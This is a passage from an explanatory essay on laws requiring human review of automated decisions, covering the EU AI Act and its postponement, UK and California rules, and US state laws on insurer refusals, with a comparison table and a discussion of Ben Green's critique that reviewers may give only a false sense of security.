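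Sometimes even the provider doesn't know enough to inform the reviewers. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank to turn the Act's requirements into questions for developers of a hypothetical recruitment system. The system uses another company's language model to read applications and rank candidates. The Act makes the company that builds the recruitment system responsible for its compliance, but that company may be unable to get the technical information it needs about the model. Recruiters may then have to oversee rankings without knowing the model's limitations.

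None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation known as the AI Omnibus entered into force on 27 July and postponed them, the National Law Review reports. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, an article by the law firm Cuatrecasas, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment or access to essential services. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI that is part of a product covered by EU safety law, such as a medical device.

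Organisations may need the extra time. *The EU AI Act* (Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, 2026), a compliance guide for hospitals written before the postponement, cites a survey in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for their obligations. Companies that break the rules on high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover. Each member state decides how far these fines apply to public authorities, so a benefits office might never face one.

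### Meaningful involvement in the UK and California

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 of the UK GDPR. Under the new wording, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, meaning automated evaluation of a person. The Act doesn't otherwise define "meaningful", but it lets the government specify by regulation which kinds of involvement count as meaningful.

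The Act also lets organisations make most automated decisions without relying on one of the old exceptions, though stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive information such as health data. Organisations must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A British organisation therefore has less need for a token reviewer to make its decisions lawful, but it could still use one to avoid offering these safeguards.

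The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, gives more detail in its *Guidance on AI and Data Protection*, which predates the Act. Reviewers should weigh up and interpret the system's recommendation, considering all the available data and other relevant factors. They need the authority and competence to go against it. The guidance also asks organisations to monitor how often reviewers accept or reject outputs, and why. If reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its outputs, the regulator may treat the decisions as solely automated.

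This is a better use of the override rate than a quota, because frequent agreement only prompts a closer look. But reviewers might show that they assessed each case by adding a few standard sentences to the file, which would not show whether they catch errors.

California's privacy regulator adopted a more precise test in 2025. Its rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing, employment and healthcare. The technology falls outside this definition if a reviewer

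- knows how to interpret and use the output,
- reviews and analyses it together with any other relevant information, and
- has the authority to make or change the decision on that basis.

Businesses that use the technology for significant decisions must comply from 1 January 2027. They will have to notify people beforehand, explain the technology's role on request and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. A lender whose staff see only a credit score would fail the second condition for human review. One whose staff also open the applicant's bank statements might pass, even if they nearly always follow the score. The regulator's earlier drafts used a broader definition that included technology that substantially facilitates a human decision, so adding a reviewer would have made less difference.

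Passing the EU, British or Californian test releases an organisation from its special duties to the people it decides about. Suppose a competent caseworker reads all of the woman's payslips but accepts the wrong refusal because the system proposed it. The woman would have fewer rights under Article 22 than if nobody had read her claim. She could still use the ordinary appeal procedure and, once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, ask the office to explain the system's role in the refusal.

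### Doctors who review refusals by health insurers

Some American states instead require a qualified person to make certain health insurance decisions. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits AI and other software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may make that decision. They must consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's medical history and the individual circumstances. Any AI tool the insurer uses must also use information about the individual patient, not only data about groups.

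Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to individually review each refusal made on grounds of medical necessity. The director must exercise independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source. Because this covers any source, it would apply to a simple matching program such as Cigna's PxDx as well as to a language model. Signing refusals in batches without opening the files would clearly break the law.

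Neither law sets a minimum review time, so a doctor could open each file separately and close it after ten seconds. Arizona's word "solely" is also weak, because a doctor who relies mainly on the software's recommendation and glances at one other document isn't relying solely on it.

Even so, these laws could change insurers' behavior by making refusals more expensive. Cigna would have needed roughly 120 full-time doctors to spend eight minutes on each rejection its doctors signed in two months of 2022. An insurer that had to pay for such reviews might find it cheaper to approve many small claims, as Cigna had done before it built its system. Patients would then benefit even if doctors were no better than before at spotting wrong recommendations. The effect depends on enforcement, and many Americans would not benefit because state insurance laws generally don't apply to health plans that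 employers fund themselves.

### What the rules measure

The table compares what each set of rules demands. A dash means that the provisions and guidance discussed here don't address the point.

| Rules | Competence | Time | Information | Authority | Records | Proof that errors are caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Competence and training | – | The system's abilities and limits, and how to interpret its output | To disregard, override or reverse an output | Automatic logs, for at least six months | – |
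| GDPR, Article 22, with the 2018 guidelines | Competence to change the decision | – | All relevant data | To change the decision | The organisation must be able to show that it complies | – |
| UK law, with the regulator's guidance | Competence to go against the recommendation | – | All available data and other relevant factors | To go against the recommendation | How often and why reviewers accept or reject outputs | Evidence of genuine assessment, but no catch rate |
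| California's rules on automated decisions | Knowing how to interpret and use the output | – | The output and any other relevant information | To make or change the decision | A risk assessment of the technology's use | – |
| Arizona's HB 2175 | A medical director | – | More than another source's recommendation | Independent medical judgement | – | – |
| California's SB 1120 | A licensed professional competent in the clinical issues | – | The provider's recommendation, medical history and individual circumstances | Only this person may decide on medical necessity | The state may inspect the tool | Periodic reviews of the tool's performance, but not of the reviewer's |

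The rules mostly regulate who the reviewer is and what the reviewer may do. Good review depends on both, as the failures in Poland and at Cigna show. But a reviewer can meet all the requirements and still miss most errors. The very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment had the training, the images and the freedom to disagree, yet wrong suggestions misled them.

Lawmakers have some reason not to set a minimum review time. A legal minimum of eight minutes would be too long for a simple claim and too short for a complicated one, and reviewers could meet it by leaving the file open. They have less reason to leave out results, since an organisation can measure the share of errors its reviewers catch by using seeded errors and blind second reviews. A law could require organisations to measure how many errors reviewers catch and create, and to report the figures to a regulator,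 without setting one pass mark for every use.

### Whether a duty to review does more harm than good

The legal scholar Ben Green argues that better definitions will not be enough, because people are generally unable to do what oversight policies expect of them. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials keep their discretion, and others require meaningful oversight. Green says these rules make matters worse by giving governments and the public a false sense of security about flawed algorithms. They also let agencies and vendors blame the human reviewer, Elish's moral crumple zone, for faults in the system or in the decision to adopt it.

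Green's claim about ability is too strong as a general rule. The intensive-care physicians stopped 83% of unsafe recommendations, and reviewers' performance depends on the task and how the organisation sets it up. His claim about false security needs evidence that governments adopt systems they would have rejected if they couldn't promise human review. This is plausible but hard to test. A practitioner quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complains of the attitude Green describes, saying that too many people treat human oversight as a panacea.

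Green would make agencies justify an algorithm before they use it. An agency would first have to show that the algorithm is appropriate for the decision and produce evidence that any proposed human oversight works. The public could then examine the justification, and a democratically accountable body would have to approve it.

The benefits office could feasibly run a trial of its reviewers. The three reviewers would need between five and six days to check the 370 or so wrong decisions needed for a fairly precise catch rate, mixed with as many correct ones. The measured catch rate would probably be too high, because half of the decisions would be wrong and the reviewers would know that they were in a trial. But a low catch rate under these easy conditions would be a strong reason not to rely on review. The political approval could take much longer than the trial, and meanwhile claimants would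 miss any benefit from a system that makes fewer mistakes than caseworkers do.

Defenders of review duties can reply that even imperfect review makes someone responsible for the decision and gives people a way to contest it. A claimant can ask a caseworker why one month's earnings counted as her normal income, and the caseworker can correct the mistake. The Uber drivers had a case partly because the law distinguishes real human involvement from symbolic. None of them could have learned why Uber had closed his account from evidence gathered before deployment, however good it was.

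The reply is more convincing about contesting decisions than about responsibility. A caseworker with 65 seconds per file takes the blame for errors they had no fair chance to prevent. Holding the office responsible would be fairer, and the AI Act places its duties on organisations, not individual reviewers. A right to contest also doesn't require someone to approve every decision in advance, since the GDPR grants it for some decisions that no person made. But on its own, that right helps only the few people who complain.

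Green's proposal is compatible with the right to contest, because it applies before the system makes any decisions and the right applies afterwards. The AI Act already contains part of each. Under Article 27, public bodies must assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it, and describe how people will oversee it. The benefits office could comply by describing its three reviewers, their training and the override button. Green would also require the office to show how many of the system's errors those reviewers catch.
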